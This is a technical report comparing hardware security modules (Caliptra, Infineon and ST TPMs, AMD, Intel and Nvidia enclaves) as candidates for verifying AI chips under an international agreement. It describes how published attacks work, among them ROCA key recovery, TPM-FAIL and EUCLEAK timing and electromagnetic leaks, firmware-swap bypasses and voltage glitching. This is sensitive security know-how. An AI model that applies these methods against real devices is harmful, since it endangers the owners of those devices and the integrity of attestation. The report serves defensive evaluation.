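Version 2.0 also used a different manufacturing process, which CHIPS Alliance calls "advanced"; it calls the process for version 1.1 "moderately advanced". If the newer process packs cells more tightly, the number of gates grew by more than 1.8 times. The clock target may have changed as well, since the 1.1 results are for 500 MHz and the 2.0 design is reported to work at 400 MHz. A slower target lets the synthesis tool choose smaller cells, which would also make the growth look smaller than it was.

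The memory figures are inconclusive. Caliptra's instruction and data memories doubled from 128 KiB to 256 KiB each, the size listed for version 2.1 in CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Hardware Specification*. But memory area grew by only a third between versions 1.1 and 2.0. Either the newer process stores bits more densely, or the 2.0 results came from a design that still had some of the smaller memories.

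The reported number of flip-flops rose from 45,601 in version 1.0 to 164,505 in 1.1, almost certainly because the counting method changed. Standard-cell area rose by only 5%. A tool that checks the netlist against the RTL compared 156,211 points in 1.0 and 166,241 in 1.1, a rise of 6%, and most such points are normally flip-flops. Cells that hold several bits may have been counted as one flip-flop each in 1.0 and bit by bit in 1.1.

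That check succeeded for both versions, but CHIPS Alliance had not yet run it on the new netlist when it published the 2.0 figures, so the evidence that the 2.0 area still includes all the countermeasures is weaker.

### Converting the area to gate equivalents

The flip-flop count for version 1.1 allows a rough estimate in GE. Its 164,505 flip-flops come to about 930 kGE at 5.67 GE each, the size of a flip-flop in Nangate's 45-nanometer library. If flip-flops take up 65% of the logic area, as they seem to in version 2.0, the 1.1 core has about 1,400 kGE of logic. If they take up only half, it has nearly 1,900 kGE. OpenTitan's whole chip has about 2,260 kGE of logic, so even the first version of Caliptra is not much smaller when both are measured in GE.

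Microsoft's gate count is lower than this estimate implies. Multiplying 1,400 kGE by the growth factor of 1.8 gives more than 2,500 kGE for the 2.0 core alone, but Microsoft reports 1,640,145 gates for a subsystem that contains a later version of the core and many other components. Microsoft's post does not define a gate. Microsoft may use a larger reference cell than the smallest NAND2, or flip-flops in an advanced process may take less area relative to a NAND2 gate than they do at 45 nanometers.

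The gate count can't be a cell count like the one for version 2.0 either, because the subsystem would then have only about 81,000 (5%) more cells than the 2.0 core, even though it includes a second processor and several controllers. It's safer to use area only to compare versions of the core, and the gate count only to compare parts of the subsystem.

### Which functions caused the growth

By Microsoft's count, the cryptographic accelerators, the key vault (protected storage for keys) and the logic that moves keys make up about 1.02 million gates, or about 62% of the 2.1 subsystem. The processors, the host interface and the recovery interfaces make up the remaining 620,000 or so. In OpenTitan, cryptography, entropy and key management take up 52% of the logic, so cryptography and related functions account for more than half of both designs.

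CHIPS Alliance's synthesis results treat the core as one unit, so they don't show what each new function cost. The release notes and integration documents do show what the engineers added. The last column of this table is a judgment about AI verification and doesn't come from the project:

| Addition | Version | Purpose | Would a verification module need it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ML-DSA signatures | 2.0 | Signatures designed to withstand quantum computers | Probably, since AI chips may stay in use for years |
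| ECDH key exchange | 2.0 | Agreeing on a secret key over an open connection | Only if its reports have to be secret |
| ML-KEM key exchange | 2.1 | The same, designed to withstand quantum computers | Only if its reports have to be secret |
| AES | 2.0 | Encryption | Only if its reports have to be secret |
| Subsystem mode | 2.0 | Taking over duties from the host chip | Probably, to reduce reliance on the host |
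| Storage key management | 2.1 | Protecting the keys of self-encrypting drives | No |

The Adams Bridge accelerator handles both ML-DSA and ML-KEM. It needs eight SRAMs of its own, so post-quantum cryptography enlarged both the logic and the memory. Microsoft says the 2.1 version also has countermeasures against side-channel attacks. Such countermeasures are the main reason for the size of OpenTitan's KMAC.

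Subsystem mode adds hardware around the core that version 1 relied on the host chip to provide. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Integration Specification* (2025) lists a second processor for the chipmaker's own firmware (the control unit), a fuse controller, a life-cycle controller, and an interface for receiving firmware from outside the chip. Part of the growth from the 1.1 core to the 2.1 subsystem therefore comes from including circuits that the host chip used to supply. For example, a chip with version 1 already needed a circuit to read its fuses, and subsystem mode includes that circuit in the published design, where outsiders can read it.

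The subsystem still has no fixed total size. The chipmaker chooses the sizes of the control unit's ROM and working memory, connects all the SRAM, and substitutes its own bus for the sample one that links the parts. An inspector would have to review these choices for each chip.

OCP L.O.C.K., which manages storage keys, is an example of how a shared design grows beyond what any one user needs. Microsoft developed it with Google, Samsung, Kioxia and Solidigm for storage devices. A GPU maker can disable it through an input that must stay constant, but the circuit description stays in the common design. Removing it would produce a variant that others have not reviewed, and CHIPS Alliance asks chipmakers not to modify the design. For a verification module, the choice would be between a larger common design that many parties have checked and a smaller one that the agreement's parties would have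 to check alone.

Caliptra's optional random number generator already reuses OpenTitan's entropy source and CSRNG, which together take 217 kGE in Earl Grey. A state that had checked these blocks in one project could concentrate on how the other project connects them, but a flaw in the shared code would affect both.

### Firmware

Caliptra's firmware is written in Rust, which prevents many memory errors. The project versions the ROM, the first mutable code and the runtime separately, so a verifier would need an expected measurement for each combination in use.

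Without a line count, the code's size can still be bounded by the memories that hold it. The first mutable code and the runtime had to fit in 128 KiB of instruction memory in version 1, and have 256 KiB in version 2.1. The hardware specification lists the 2.1 ROM as 96 KiB, but the addresses next to that figure span only 48 KiB, so one of the two must be wrong.

An inspector without the source code would have to read the compiled program. VeeR's instructions take two or four bytes. Assuming an average of three, a full 48 KiB ROM would hold about 16,000 instructions, a 96 KiB ROM about 33,000, and 256 KiB of instruction memory about 87,000. These are rough upper limits, because part of each memory holds constants or is empty.

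The control unit's firmware adds to that. It includes a ROM written in Rust and a runtime based on Tock, an operating system for small processors. The chipmaker adds code for its own chip, so the firmware differs between products and has no common size limit.

The circuit description is probably much longer than the firmware. A SemiWiki post about Caspia, a company that sells security-verification tools, reports more than 300,000 lines of RTL in over 700 files. The post also claims 10 critical and more than 50 high-priority findings. Caspia has a commercial interest in large numbers, and the line count may include generated or unused files, so these figures are not good measures of Caliptra's size or quality.

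### The 2023 firmware review

Kisliakov and colleagues reviewed version 0.9 in August and September 2023, according to NCC Group's *Public Report* (2023). Two consultants spent 30 person-days on the ROM, the first mutable code and the runtime, while two others supervised or observed. The team examined the hardware design only where needed to understand the firmware. Microsoft set goals such as making sure that nobody could bypass the firmware checks or silently drop a measurement.

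The review produced 26 findings, of which two were high-risk, five medium, six low and 13 informational. That is almost one per person-day, which suggests that more time would have turned up more. The consultants say they couldn't cover all of the firmware's hundreds of "unsafe" blocks, where Rust suspends some of its memory checks, so they gave priority to those an outsider could reach. They found no critical memory error and only one low-impact case of memory corruption.

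Both high-risk findings were logic errors that bear directly on attestation. The first involved a hashing accelerator that Caliptra shared with the host and that the ROM used to check new firmware. The step that confirmed Caliptra had exclusive use of the accelerator could be interrupted, so a malicious host could make the ROM check a clean image and then load a different one.

The second was in the part of the runtime that keeps measurements in a tree, with a branch for each component. Adding a branch could change a setting in its parent, which changed the key for other branches. The key that signed a report could then differ from the one in the certificate that Caliptra had issued for it. This is easy to miss when reading the code line by line, because each step works as written and the error appears only when two branches interact.

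The project's developers fixed 25 of the findings by mid-October and accepted the risk of one informational item. Version 2.0 later reserved the hashing accelerator for Caliptra, in line with the consultants' advice. For a verification module, this kind of protection takes less work than further review, because it removes an interaction that an inspector would otherwise have to analyze.

The consultants were less satisfied with the defenses against fault injection, which can make a processor skip an instruction. Caliptra relied on a counter that detects skipped function calls. The counter covered only functions in the ROM that the developers had marked by hand, and it didn't protect reads from memory or fuses. Kisliakov and colleagues compared such software defenses to "whack-a-mole" and recommended hardware sensors. The owner of an AI chip could attack it for months without interruption,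 so a verification module should probably include sensors, but they would add analog circuits that are hard to inspect.

The consultants also had to work from an outdated specification for the part of the runtime where 11 of the 26 findings occurred, because the newest draft was available only to members of the Trusted Computing Group. A foreign state could face the same obstacle even if it had all the source code.

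### Later reviews and formal checks

The 2023 review followed SAFE, a program of the Open Compute Project, an industry group for data-center hardware. According to NCC Group, an approved company starts from a threat model (a list of attackers and what they might attempt), reviews the product, publishes a short report, and then evaluates later changes incrementally. The result shows that a review took place under a common method, but it does not certify the product as secure. CHIPS Alliance (2025) said in slides that SAFE reviewers had audited Caliptra's RTL as well as its ROM and firmware.

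Bryankel adds that independent companies carry out formal property verification on each release. A tool tries to prove statements about the circuit, such as "this register never changes after the lock bit is set", for every possible input. The post is evidence that this work happened, but it does not name the companies or list the properties, so an inspecting state would still have to see which statements the tools proved. The project publishes its tests and coverage reports, and an outside reviewer could rerun the tests.

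The slides describe Caliptra as "CMVP capable", meaning the design should be able to pass validation under CMVP, the program that validates products against FIPS 140. CHIPS Alliance leaves certification to the companies that build the chips.

### Flaws found in version 2

In August 2026 the project disclosed a flaw that seriously affects attestation. OSV's *Caliptra Update-Reset Secure-Boot Bypass via Attacker-Chosen AXI Staging Address (TOCTOU)*, an entry in a public vulnerability database, describes how it works in subsystem mode. During a firmware update, the core's ROM reads the new image from memory outside the core, but it did not check that the address it received was the one fixed in the chip's design. Compromised control-unit firmware could supply another address, wait for the ROM to verify the image, and change the image before the ROM loaded it. Caliptra would then run the altered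 firmware while still reporting the hash of the original.

As in the accelerator flaw from 2023, the ROM checks one image and loads another. This flaw also comes from an addition, the external staging area. Version 2.1 introduced it because subsystem mode shrinks the mailbox memory, so new firmware no longer fits inside the core. The change saved memory in the core but moved an image that Caliptra was about to trust into memory that other parts of the chip could reach.

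The attack requires control of the control unit's firmware and access to unprotected memory. An ordinary buyer can regard that as a serious obstacle, because the attacker would first have to break into the control unit. In an AI agreement, the chipmaker may write that firmware itself, which would largely remove this obstacle. The faulty code is in ROM, so chips made with versions 2.1.0 or 2.1.1 will keep it.

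OSV's *CVE-2026-11836* (2026) describes a milder flaw in versions 2.0 and 2.1, where a permission to unlock debugging on one device could work on others that share the same unlocking authority. A fresh random number in each exchange still prevents anyone from reusing an old permission. Caliptra's hardware also clears its device secrets when it enters debug mode, so unlocking a chip this way should not expose its signing keys.

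## Discrete TPMs: closed designs with public certificates

The OpenTitan and Caliptra projects publish their source code, but makers of discrete Trusted Platform Modules (TPMs), such as Infineon, STMicroelectronics (ST) and Nuvoton, keep most of theirs secret. Buyers get a certificate from a government agency instead. TPMs are therefore of little use for estimating the size of a verification module, but they have a long public record of evaluation, including serious flaws that evaluators missed.

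### What a TPM does

All modern TPMs accept the same commands, set out in the Trusted Computing Group's public specification, so a PC maker can replace one company's chip with another's. Infineon's SLB 9672 is a typical example. According to Infineon's *OPTIGA™ TPM SLB9672 TPM 2.0 FW15.xx Datasheet* (2024), it has a serial connection running at up to 33 MHz, 24 registers for measurements and 51 kB of non-volatile memory. It also generates random numbers and keys, hashes, encrypts and signs.

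The computer's firmware takes the measurements and sends them to the TPM, which signs them when a remote verifier asks for a report. The verifier traces the signing key to a certificate that the TPM's maker issued for that chip.

Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) certifies the SLB 9672. Its certification report (BSI, 2024) lists what the chip relies on its environment to do, including supplying correct measurements. A TPM therefore signs whatever the host sends, as version 1 of Caliptra does. The chip also communicates over exposed wires on a circuit board, where a data center operator could insert a device that alters the messages.

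Each SLB 9672 leaves the factory with three endorsement keys, which prove that it is a genuine Infineon chip. BSI notes that Infineon generates these keys outside the chip, in a secure room, along with the seed from which the chip can derive more. ST also generates its keys outside the chip and stores them encrypted on a server until it writes them to the chip (Collart, 2026, *Trusted Platform Module ST33TPHF2XSPI TPM Firmware 1.771 ST33TPHF2XI2C TPM Firmware 2.771*).

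This makes it easy for the maker to certify the keys, but a maker that kept copies could impersonate its chips, as with Caliptra's seeds. A verification module should probably generate its own key. Inspectors would then need another way to confirm that the key belongs to a chip they have approved.

### What can be said about size

TPM makers rarely publish gate counts or firmware sizes, and there appears to be no public gate count for the SLB 9672 or ST's comparable chip, the ST33. Outside evidence gives only loose bounds on their size.

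The die cannot be larger than its package. The drawings in Infineon's *OPTIGA™ TPM SLB 9672 TPM2.0 Data Sheet* (2022) show that the chips ship in tape with pockets 5.25 mm square, so the die must cover less than 27.6 mm². In Nangate's 45-nanometer library, that area would hold about 34.5 million GE, or 15 times the logic in OpenTitan's Earl Grey. The actual logic count is certainly far lower, because the package is larger than the die and much of the die is memory.

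The list of parts allows a better estimate. According to Collart, the ST33 has a 32-bit SC300 processor (a hardened version of Arm's Cortex-M3), accelerators for AES, DES and public-key cryptography, a random number generator, tamper sensors and an active shield over the circuit. Earl Grey has rough counterparts to several of these. Its processor, OTBN, AES, entropy source and memory controllers total about 840 kGE of logic. Adding HMAC and CSRNG, which a TPM could replace with firmware, brings the total to about 1,020 kGE.

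This estimates the size of a TPM built from OpenTitan's blocks, and real TPMs may well be smaller. For example, Earl Grey runs two copies of its processor in lockstep, while ST's security target mentions signatures on code and data to protect against faults. But the estimate leaves out the DES accelerator, the sensors, the shield and the serial port. A figure of several hundred kGE to 1 million GE seems reasonable, but no published measurement confirms it.

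The size of the firmware is even harder to bound. The 51 kB in Infineon's datasheet is space for keys, counters and users' data, not the program. A figure for total flash memory wouldn't be enough either. Collart says the ST33 stores two complete copies of its updatable firmware, so that the chip can fall back on one if the other fails or an update stops halfway. Dividing the flash size by the average instruction length would therefore count the same program twice.

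The Trusted Computing Group publishes reference code for the TPM commands, which runs to tens of thousands of lines of C. libtpms, an open-source library that gives virtual machines a software TPM, builds on this code. The size of the reference code is a useful indication of how much logic the standard command set needs, but a chip's firmware contains other layers too. According to BSI, the SLB 9672's firmware consists of boot software, an operating system, four cryptographic libraries, a hardware support library, an update program and the TPM application. The reference code corresponds mainly to the TPM application.

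TPMs have to support many kinds of keys, permissions and storage because PC makers and operating systems use them for different purposes. A verification module that only signs reports could drop most of these features and their commands, so the size of TPM firmware is a poor guide to the minimum such a module would need.

### How evaluators tested the SLB 9672

BSI issued certificate 1244 for firmware version 15.24 of the SLB 9672 on 2 October 2024, and it is valid until 1 October 2029. The level is EAL4 plus AVA_VAN.4, which means testing against attackers of "moderate" strength, and a basic procedure for handling flaws. The evaluation followed a protection profile (a standard list of security requirements) that the French agency ANSSI had certified for TPMs.

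TÜV Informationstechnik, a German testing laboratory, completed the evaluation on 25 September 2024. BSI says the laboratory checked samples of Infineon's own tests, repeated some of them and added others. The laboratory used several versions of the chip, including some that could load test programs or had security mechanisms switched off. Switching off some mechanisms lets testers examine one defense without interference from the others.

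The evaluators also fired lasers at the chip to try to bypass access control, measured its power use and electromagnetic emissions to look for keys, and tested whether its sensors and memory encryption worked. They checked that the factory's test functions stayed disabled and tried to misuse TPM commands. BSI reports that no attack of moderate strength succeeded, but gives no figures for the time spent or how close any attack came. Those details are in the laboratory's evaluation report, which is confidential.

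A foreign state would have further reasons for caution. Infineon developed the product and applied for the certificate, and the laboratory did part of the penetration testing in Infineon's test environment. Common Criteria permits these arrangements, but they would give a maker that wanted to hide something considerable influence over what the laboratory saw.

EAL4 certification is also not fully recognized worldwide. BSI says that a European agreement recognizes the whole certificate, while the worldwide Common Criteria arrangement recognizes it only up to EAL2, plus the procedure for handling flaws. Worldwide recognition therefore does not cover the review of source code and circuit descriptions, which matters most to an inspector. China has joined neither agreement.

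The chip also has a FIPS 140-2 level 2 certificate, which Infineon dates to 24 October 2022. BSI certified firmware 15.24 nearly two years later, so the FIPS certificate can cover that firmware only if the US and Canadian authorities later added it.

### Eight certificates for one line of firmware

Each change of firmware needs a new certificate or a formal extension of the old one. The SLB 9672 has several lines of firmware, and the version numbers in the first line start with 15. These are its main certificates:

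| BSI certificate | Issued | Firmware | Certified functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1113-V2 | August 2021 | 15.20 and 15.21 | Standard TPM profile |
| 1113-V5 | 2023 | 15.20 to 15.23 | Standard TPM profile |
| 1244 | October 2024 | 15.24 | Standard TPM profile |
| 1113-V6 | August 2025 | 15.20 to 15.23 | Firmware update only |
| 1277 | 2026 | 15.25 | Standard TPM profile |

This line has had eight certificates in about five years, including the original from 2021 and two from 2022 that are listed by number on sec-certs, a site that collects certification data. BSI has followed a similar pattern for two other lines, which also cover the SLB 9673, a version with a different serial connection. Their first certificates were 1178 and 1179. The sec-certs site lists 1245 for the first line in 2024 and 1246 for the second, dated 14 October 2024.

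Repeat evaluations take less work than new ones. For certificate 1244, the laboratory reused earlier results because the hardware had not changed apart from calibration values for the temperature sensor. The new version updated the operating system, replaced the cryptographic library and fixed several bugs. A verification module with mutable firmware would also need repeat evaluations as its firmware changed, and every party to the agreement would have to accept each new version.

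Secondary sources need checking against BSI's reports. For example, the sec-certs summary field lists AVA_VAN.5 for two of the certificates, while BSI's reports list AVA_VAN.4.

In August 2025, BSI reduced the scope of the certificate for the four older firmware versions. BSI (2025) attributes this to "recently acquired new knowledge" but doesn't say what the knowledge was. The chips, firmware and software were identical to those certified in 2023. The new certificate no longer covers signing, attestation or storing keys for users, only the process of updating to newer firmware. It still carries the label EAL4 with AVA_VAN.4.

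A buyer who looked only at the label would therefore see no change, although the chip had lost its certification for almost everything a TPM does. Infineon's TPMs report a byte that indicates whether their firmware is certified, but a chip running version 15.23 should still report that it is, because the firmware did not change. A remote verifier would have to compare the version number with BSI's current list.

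The update route is probably the best-protected part of the chip. BSI lists two signature schemes for it: ECDSA, a common scheme based on elliptic curves, and XMSS, which relies only on hash functions and should withstand quantum computers. This fits the purpose of the reduced certificate, because old chips need a trustworthy way to get the corrected firmware.

### The ST33's security target

ST revised the security target for its ST33 TPMs on 21 May 2026. A security target contains only the maker's own claims, so it is weaker evidence than a certificate, but the revision still shows how the requirements for TPMs are changing.

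Collart claims conformity with a new protection profile, certified in 2026. The profile requires AVA_VAN.4, but ST claims AVA_VAN.5, which means resistance to attackers of "high" strength. ST also claims stricter security at its development and production sites, and a fuller procedure for handling flaws, than Infineon does.

ST's target adds two threats to those in the profile. An attacker could forge an update, or install an older, genuine version that has known flaws, as an operator could on a Caliptra chip with its version check turned off. The ST33's loader must accept only permitted versions, and must either complete an update or leave the chip in a safe state.

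ST also assumes that the chip may be in an uncontrolled place without guaranteed physical security. This fits an AI chip in a distrusted state's data center better than the assumptions behind many server products do. But ST's measures are meant to stop the chip's user, and the threat model doesn't cover a dishonest ST.

### Failures in certified chips

The best way to judge a certificate is by how often certified chips have turned out to be insecure. Four cases between 2017 and 2024 are particularly relevant to TPMs.

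In 2017, researchers from Masaryk University in the Czech Republic and their partners disclosed a flaw called ROCA in Infineon's code for generating RSA keys. An RSA private key consists of two large secret primes, and the public key contains their product. To save time, Infineon's library built each prime in the form

p = k × M + (65537^a mod M),

where M is the product of many small primes, and only k and a are random. This left far fewer possible primes than there should have been. It also left a visible pattern in the product, so anyone could quickly test whether a public key was weak. For many key lengths, including the common 2,048 bits, an attacker could then work out the private key without touching the chip. The cost for 2,048 bits was high for an individual but well within a government's reach. The affected products included TPMs and chips certified at EAL5+, and the flaw had been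 there since at least 2012.

TPM-FAIL, disclosed in 2019, affected an ST33 with an EAL4+ certificate as well as Intel's firmware-based TPM. The attack exploits ECDSA signatures, which follow the formula

s = (h + r × d) ÷ k mod n.

Here h is the hash of the message, d is the private key, r and s form the published signature, n is a public constant, and k is a secret random number, fresh for each signature. Anyone who learns k can solve for d. On the affected chips, signing took slightly less time when k began with several zeros. Using only accurate timing, without lasers or probes, researchers collected many signatures, picked out the fast ones, and mathematically combined these partial clues about k to recover d.

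EUCLEAK, which the French security laboratory NinjaLab published in September 2024, attacks the same formula. The time Infineon's library took to invert k varied, and the variation showed up in the chip's electromagnetic emissions. With physical access and equipment costing roughly €11,000, NinjaLab extracted a key from a YubiKey security token containing an Infineon chip. It concluded that Infineon's TPMs had the flaw too. By NinjaLab's count, the flaw had gone unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 certification evaluations.

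EUCLEAK may be the "new knowledge" behind BSI's decision of August 2025. Infineon replaced a cryptographic library in version 15.24, which BSI certified a month after NinjaLab's disclosure. For older versions, BSI still certifies checking ECDSA signatures, which uses no secret, but no longer certifies making them. This doesn't prove a link to EUCLEAK, because BSI also stopped certifying RSA signing and nearly everything else in those versions.

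The fourth case involved the public reference code, in which the French security company Quarkslab reported two errors in 2023. The errors let a malformed command read or write two bytes beyond the end of a buffer. Makers that copy the reference code also copy its errors. These two also affected libtpms, and Lenovo warned that a Nuvoton TPM in some of its computers had one of them. Publishing the code let outsiders find the errors, but only after several revisions of the specification had included them.

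### The certifiers' defense and its limits

Certifiers can reply that a certificate applies to a specific version, a defined set of functions and an attacker of a stated strength. BSI says that its certificate confirms the product's security only at the date of issue, and recommends regular reassessment, for example annually, as attack methods improve. The certificate is valid for five years, while Infineon gives the chip an operating lifetime of ten. BSI can also revoke a certificate if someone finds an exploitable flaw.

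This is a fair answer when users keep old firmware after a corrected version is available. It explains much less about ROCA, TPM-FAIL and EUCLEAK. Generating keys and signing are core functions of these chips, and the weaknesses were already there when laboratories evaluated the chips. Measuring how long a signature took did not depend on faster computers becoming available.

In BSI's case, part of the explanation may be that evaluators don't rate the strength of cryptographic algorithms. BSI states that it did not do so for the SLB 9672, citing a provision of German law. Because evaluations under such rules might not catch a weakness in the mathematics, an inspecting state would need its own cryptographers to examine how the module generates keys and uses random numbers. If a designer deliberately built in a weakness like ROCA, the chips would still pass ordinary tests of signing and verifying,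 but the designer, knowing the pattern, could forge reports.

BSI requires certificate holders to immediately report any vulnerability they learn of. For commercial products, this gives the agency early warning, because makers usually want to repair their reputations. But a chipmaker helping its government cheat would have a strong reason not to report vulnerabilities.

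## Secure enclaves: security processors and isolated modes of a main processor

A secure enclave protects code and keys inside the main chip, whereas a TPM is a separate chip that has to rely on what the host sends it. Manufacturers use the term "secure enclave" for two different things. One is a security processor, such as Apple's Secure Enclave or AMD's Secure Processor, which is a small separate computer with its own firmware on the same chip as the main processor. The other is an isolated mode, such as Intel's SGX or TDX, in which the main processor itself runs the protected code and stops other software from reading it. Engineers usually call such modes trusted execution environments (TEEs).

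A security processor is a bounded block, like Caliptra, that an inspector can examine mostly on its own. An isolated mode may add very little code, but it runs on the main processor's cores and caches, so an inspector has to trust those too, which makes the trusted hardware much larger.

### Security processors

Apple's Secure Enclave has its own processor core, boot ROM and encryption engines inside the chips of iPhones and Macs. Its working memory is a reserved, encrypted region of the device's main memory, outside the chip. The enclave runs sepOS, Apple's operating system based on a version of the small L4 kernel. The device's main software can have the enclave use a key but can't read the key. The trusted computing base is the core, the ROM, the encryption engines, sepOS and the circuits that connect them to the rest of the chip.

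Apple doesn't publish a gate count for the Secure Enclave or a line count for its firmware, sepOS, which it encrypts on most products. In 2024 it said it would release the version for its AI servers unencrypted so that outside researchers could study it. Apple holds FIPS 140 certificates for the enclave's cryptographic module, but these would not cover a function added for AI verification.

AMD's Secure Processor supports SEV, which encrypts the memory of virtual machines so that the cloud company running them can't read it. According to *Formal Verification of Secure Encrypted Virtualization* (2026), SEV also relies on memory encryption, protection of the main processor's registers, and a table that records who owns each page of memory. The virtual machines run on the main cores, so SEV combines a security processor with an isolated mode of the main processor, and an inspector would have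 to trust both.

Google reviewed the Secure Processor's firmware with AMD's cooperation in 2022, and AMD has since published source code for the SEV part of it. But a separate processor can still be vulnerable. In 2021, researchers at TU Berlin briefly disturbed the supply voltage of AMD's Secure Processor, which made it accept their own firmware, and then extracted the secrets behind its attestation keys. The owner of an AI chip could try the same attack on a verification module that lacked sensors to detect it.

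### Isolated modes

SGX protects part of an application by running it in an enclave. Microcode, the low-level program stored inside an Intel processor, creates the enclave, measures its contents and controls how other software enters it.

TDX protects a whole virtual machine from the hypervisor, which normally has full control of it. With TDX, the hypervisor has to go through the TDX module, software signed by Intel that runs in a processor mode other software can't enter. The module checks each request, manages the virtual machine's memory and gives each machine its own encryption key. An SGX enclave signs the machine's attestation reports.

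Several programs must run correctly before the TDX module starts. MCHECK checks that the boot firmware has configured the processor safely. A signed loader then verifies a second loader, which verifies and installs the module. *Intel Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) Security Review* (Aktas, Cohen and colleagues, 2023) gives Intel's own list of what users must trust: the TDX module with its second loader, Intel's signed start-up modules, the SGX enclave that signs reports, and the processor hardware. The list omits the operating system and the hypervisor because TDX is designed so that users need not trust them, but its single entry for processor hardware covers nearly all of the chip.

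Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA) uses a table that assigns each page of memory to an owner, and the hardware checks every access against it. The Monitor, firmware that runs at the highest privilege level, controls the table. A second program, the realm management monitor, manages the protected virtual machines. Arm publishes open-source versions of both. No hardware with CCA was publicly available when *CCX* (2026) rebuilt SGX on top of the architecture, so the prototype ran on an emulator.

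*Keystone* (2019) describes an academic design for RISC-V processors in which a security monitor relies on registers that list which address ranges each kind of software may use. When a core enters an enclave, the monitor allows access to the enclave's range and blocks everything else, and it reverses this when the core leaves. The operating system still manages memory and schedules programs, which keeps the monitor small.

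### How much code the monitors contain

These are the main published line counts, with the largest items that each one omits:

| Code | Lines | Not included |
|---|---|---|
| Keystone's security monitor | 1,600 | Boot code, cryptography, optional features, enclave runtime |
| All of Keystone's highest-privilege code | 10,700 | Enclave runtime (1,800 to 3,600) |
| SGX functions rebuilt by CCX | 4,462 | The Arm firmware that contains them |
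| Arm firmware used by CCX | about 593,000 | The realm management monitor |
| Code added to the TDX module by version 1.5 | 34,862 | The rest of the module, the loaders and MCHECK |

None of the counts includes the processor.

The highest-privilege code in Keystone is nearly seven times as large as the monitor because it also contains a 4,000-line cryptographic library and 4,700 lines for booting and handling interruptions. The runtime brings the total to at most about 15,000 lines. *Keystone* suggests that the monitor might be small enough to verify formally, but the monitor is only about a tenth of the code an enclave relies on.

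The 4,462 lines in *CCX* are a rough guide to how much logic Intel's unpublished SGX microcode contains. Three other projects that recreated SGX needed between 5,500 and 13,719 lines. *CCX* says its additions increase the trusted firmware by less than 1%, but the firmware was already about 593,000 lines long, including a 143,000-line cryptographic library. The 593,000 figure overstates how much code runs on any one product, because Arm's firmware supports many companies' chips and a manufacturer compiles only the parts it needs. An inspector would want the count for the compiled parts.

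The choice between microcode and firmware also affects what an inspector can read. *CCX* argues that attacks on microcode are rarer, partly because firmware is larger and attackers target it more often, but that firmware is easier to update and to defend in new ways. A distrustful state may care more about being able to read the code, which it can do with open firmware but not with Intel's microcode.

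Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues (2026) report in *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with Support for Live Migration* that version 1.5 of the TDX module added 34,862 lines to version 1.0. Of these, 8,034 define tables and other data. The added code is about 22 times the size of Keystone's monitor. The main additions let a cloud company move a running virtual machine between servers and let a protected virtual machine contain others. A verification module would need neither feature.

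*Teaching an Old Dog New Tricks* (2024) lists the Xen hypervisor and the boot program coreboot at about 200,000 lines each, compared with 40,000 to 60,000 for the paper's own protected system. The smaller figure leaves out microcode, the TPM and the firmware that handles system management, because their sizes aren't public. Leaving them out is reasonable when comparing research systems, but a foreign state would be especially interested in code that no outsider has seen.

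### The size of the processor underneath

The line counts cover only a small part of an isolated mode. The main chip that Keystone's developers tested has four cores and a shared 2 MB cache. OpenTitan's Earl Grey has 128 KiB of main memory, and the macro for that memory takes 724 kGE. At the same density, the 2 MB cache would take roughly 11,600 kGE, nearly three times the counted area of all of Earl Grey.

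Server processors are far larger, with tens of billions of transistors. A two-input NAND gate normally has four transistors, so even 10 billion would equal about 2.5 billion GE, roughly 600 times the size of Earl Grey. Much of that is memory, which is regular and easier to inspect, but the remaining logic would still be much too large for a state to review completely.

An inspector can't skip the main processor, because the isolation depends on it. Its caches and branch predictors (circuits that guess which instruction comes next) can keep traces of what protected code did. *CCX* describes attacks on SGX that use these traces, including SGX-Step, which interrupts an enclave after every instruction to watch it more closely. Placing the monitor in firmware lets engineers add some defenses, but the monitor still uses the caches of whatever processor it runs on.

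Configuration settings cause a similar problem. Aktas and colleagues found a significant number of the processor's control registers that could interact with TDX, including some that could corrupt or leak its memory. Someone reviewing the module's source code would not find such a problem without knowing what the registers did.

A chipmaker that wanted to cheat could also hide a backdoor in a core and affect every enclave that runs on it. For these reasons, a verification module should probably be a separate security processor. It could then treat the main processor as untrusted, but it would still need a trustworthy way to learn what that processor had done.

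### Nvidia's confidential computing mode

AI accelerators already have a form of enclave. Nvidia introduced confidential computing with its Hopper generation of GPUs, which includes the H100. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, tried to establish how it works. Most of the firmware is closed, so they intercepted messages between Nvidia's software and the GPU and compared what they saw with Nvidia's patents. They identified these parts:

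| Part | Main security role |
|---|---|
| External Microchip controller, on some boards | Checks the firmware of the Foundation Security Processor |
| Foundation Security Processor (FSP) | Checks and starts the GPU System Processor's firmware |
| GPU System Processor (GSP) | Manages the GPU and agrees on session keys with the CPU |
| Secure Processor (SEC2) | Signs attestation reports, checks incoming data and wipes memory |
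| Copy engines | Encrypt and decrypt data moving out of and into protected memory |

The FSP, GSP and SEC2 are all small RISC-V processors. According to an Nvidia engineer cited by Gu and colleagues, they start in the order FSP, GSP, SEC2. On the newer Blackwell generation, SEC2 can also start the GSP. The division of work between them is less clear. An Nvidia talk said the FSP performs attestation, while the company's patents assign that job to SEC2. Gu and colleagues note that the exact division doesn't affect security as long as both processors are trusted. But an inspecting state would have to work it out again for each generation, and the trusted computing base would include more than one processor's firmware.

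Nvidia's Linux drivers include GSP firmware files of tens of megabytes, compared with 256 KiB of instruction memory for Caliptra's firmware. The comparison is loose because the files may include data and support for several GPUs. Still, the GSP manages memory and other resources for the entire GPU, so code unrelated to attestation runs on the same processor that negotiates the keys. A separate block, possibly based on Caliptra, would keep attestation and key negotiation apart from that code.

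For attestation, each GPU has a secret key in its fuses that only SEC2 can use. The GPU combines a fused secret with measurements of its firmware to derive another key, which signs a report with 64 measurement records. The verifier checks that Nvidia issued the GPU's certificate, uses an Nvidia service to check that the certificate hasn't been revoked, and downloads the expected measurements from another Nvidia service. An ordinary customer can accept this, but a state that doesn't trust Nvidia would depend on the company for both the report and the values to compare it with.

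Confidential mode is also meant to stop the host computer from changing the GPU's settings. Gu and colleagues tested this by reading all of the about 4.2 million positions in the H100's register space. With the mode on, 99.78% returned zero, but 1,042 still returned other values. Nvidia hasn't documented most of these registers, so the test doesn't show whether they are harmless. The researchers asked Nvidia to explain them.

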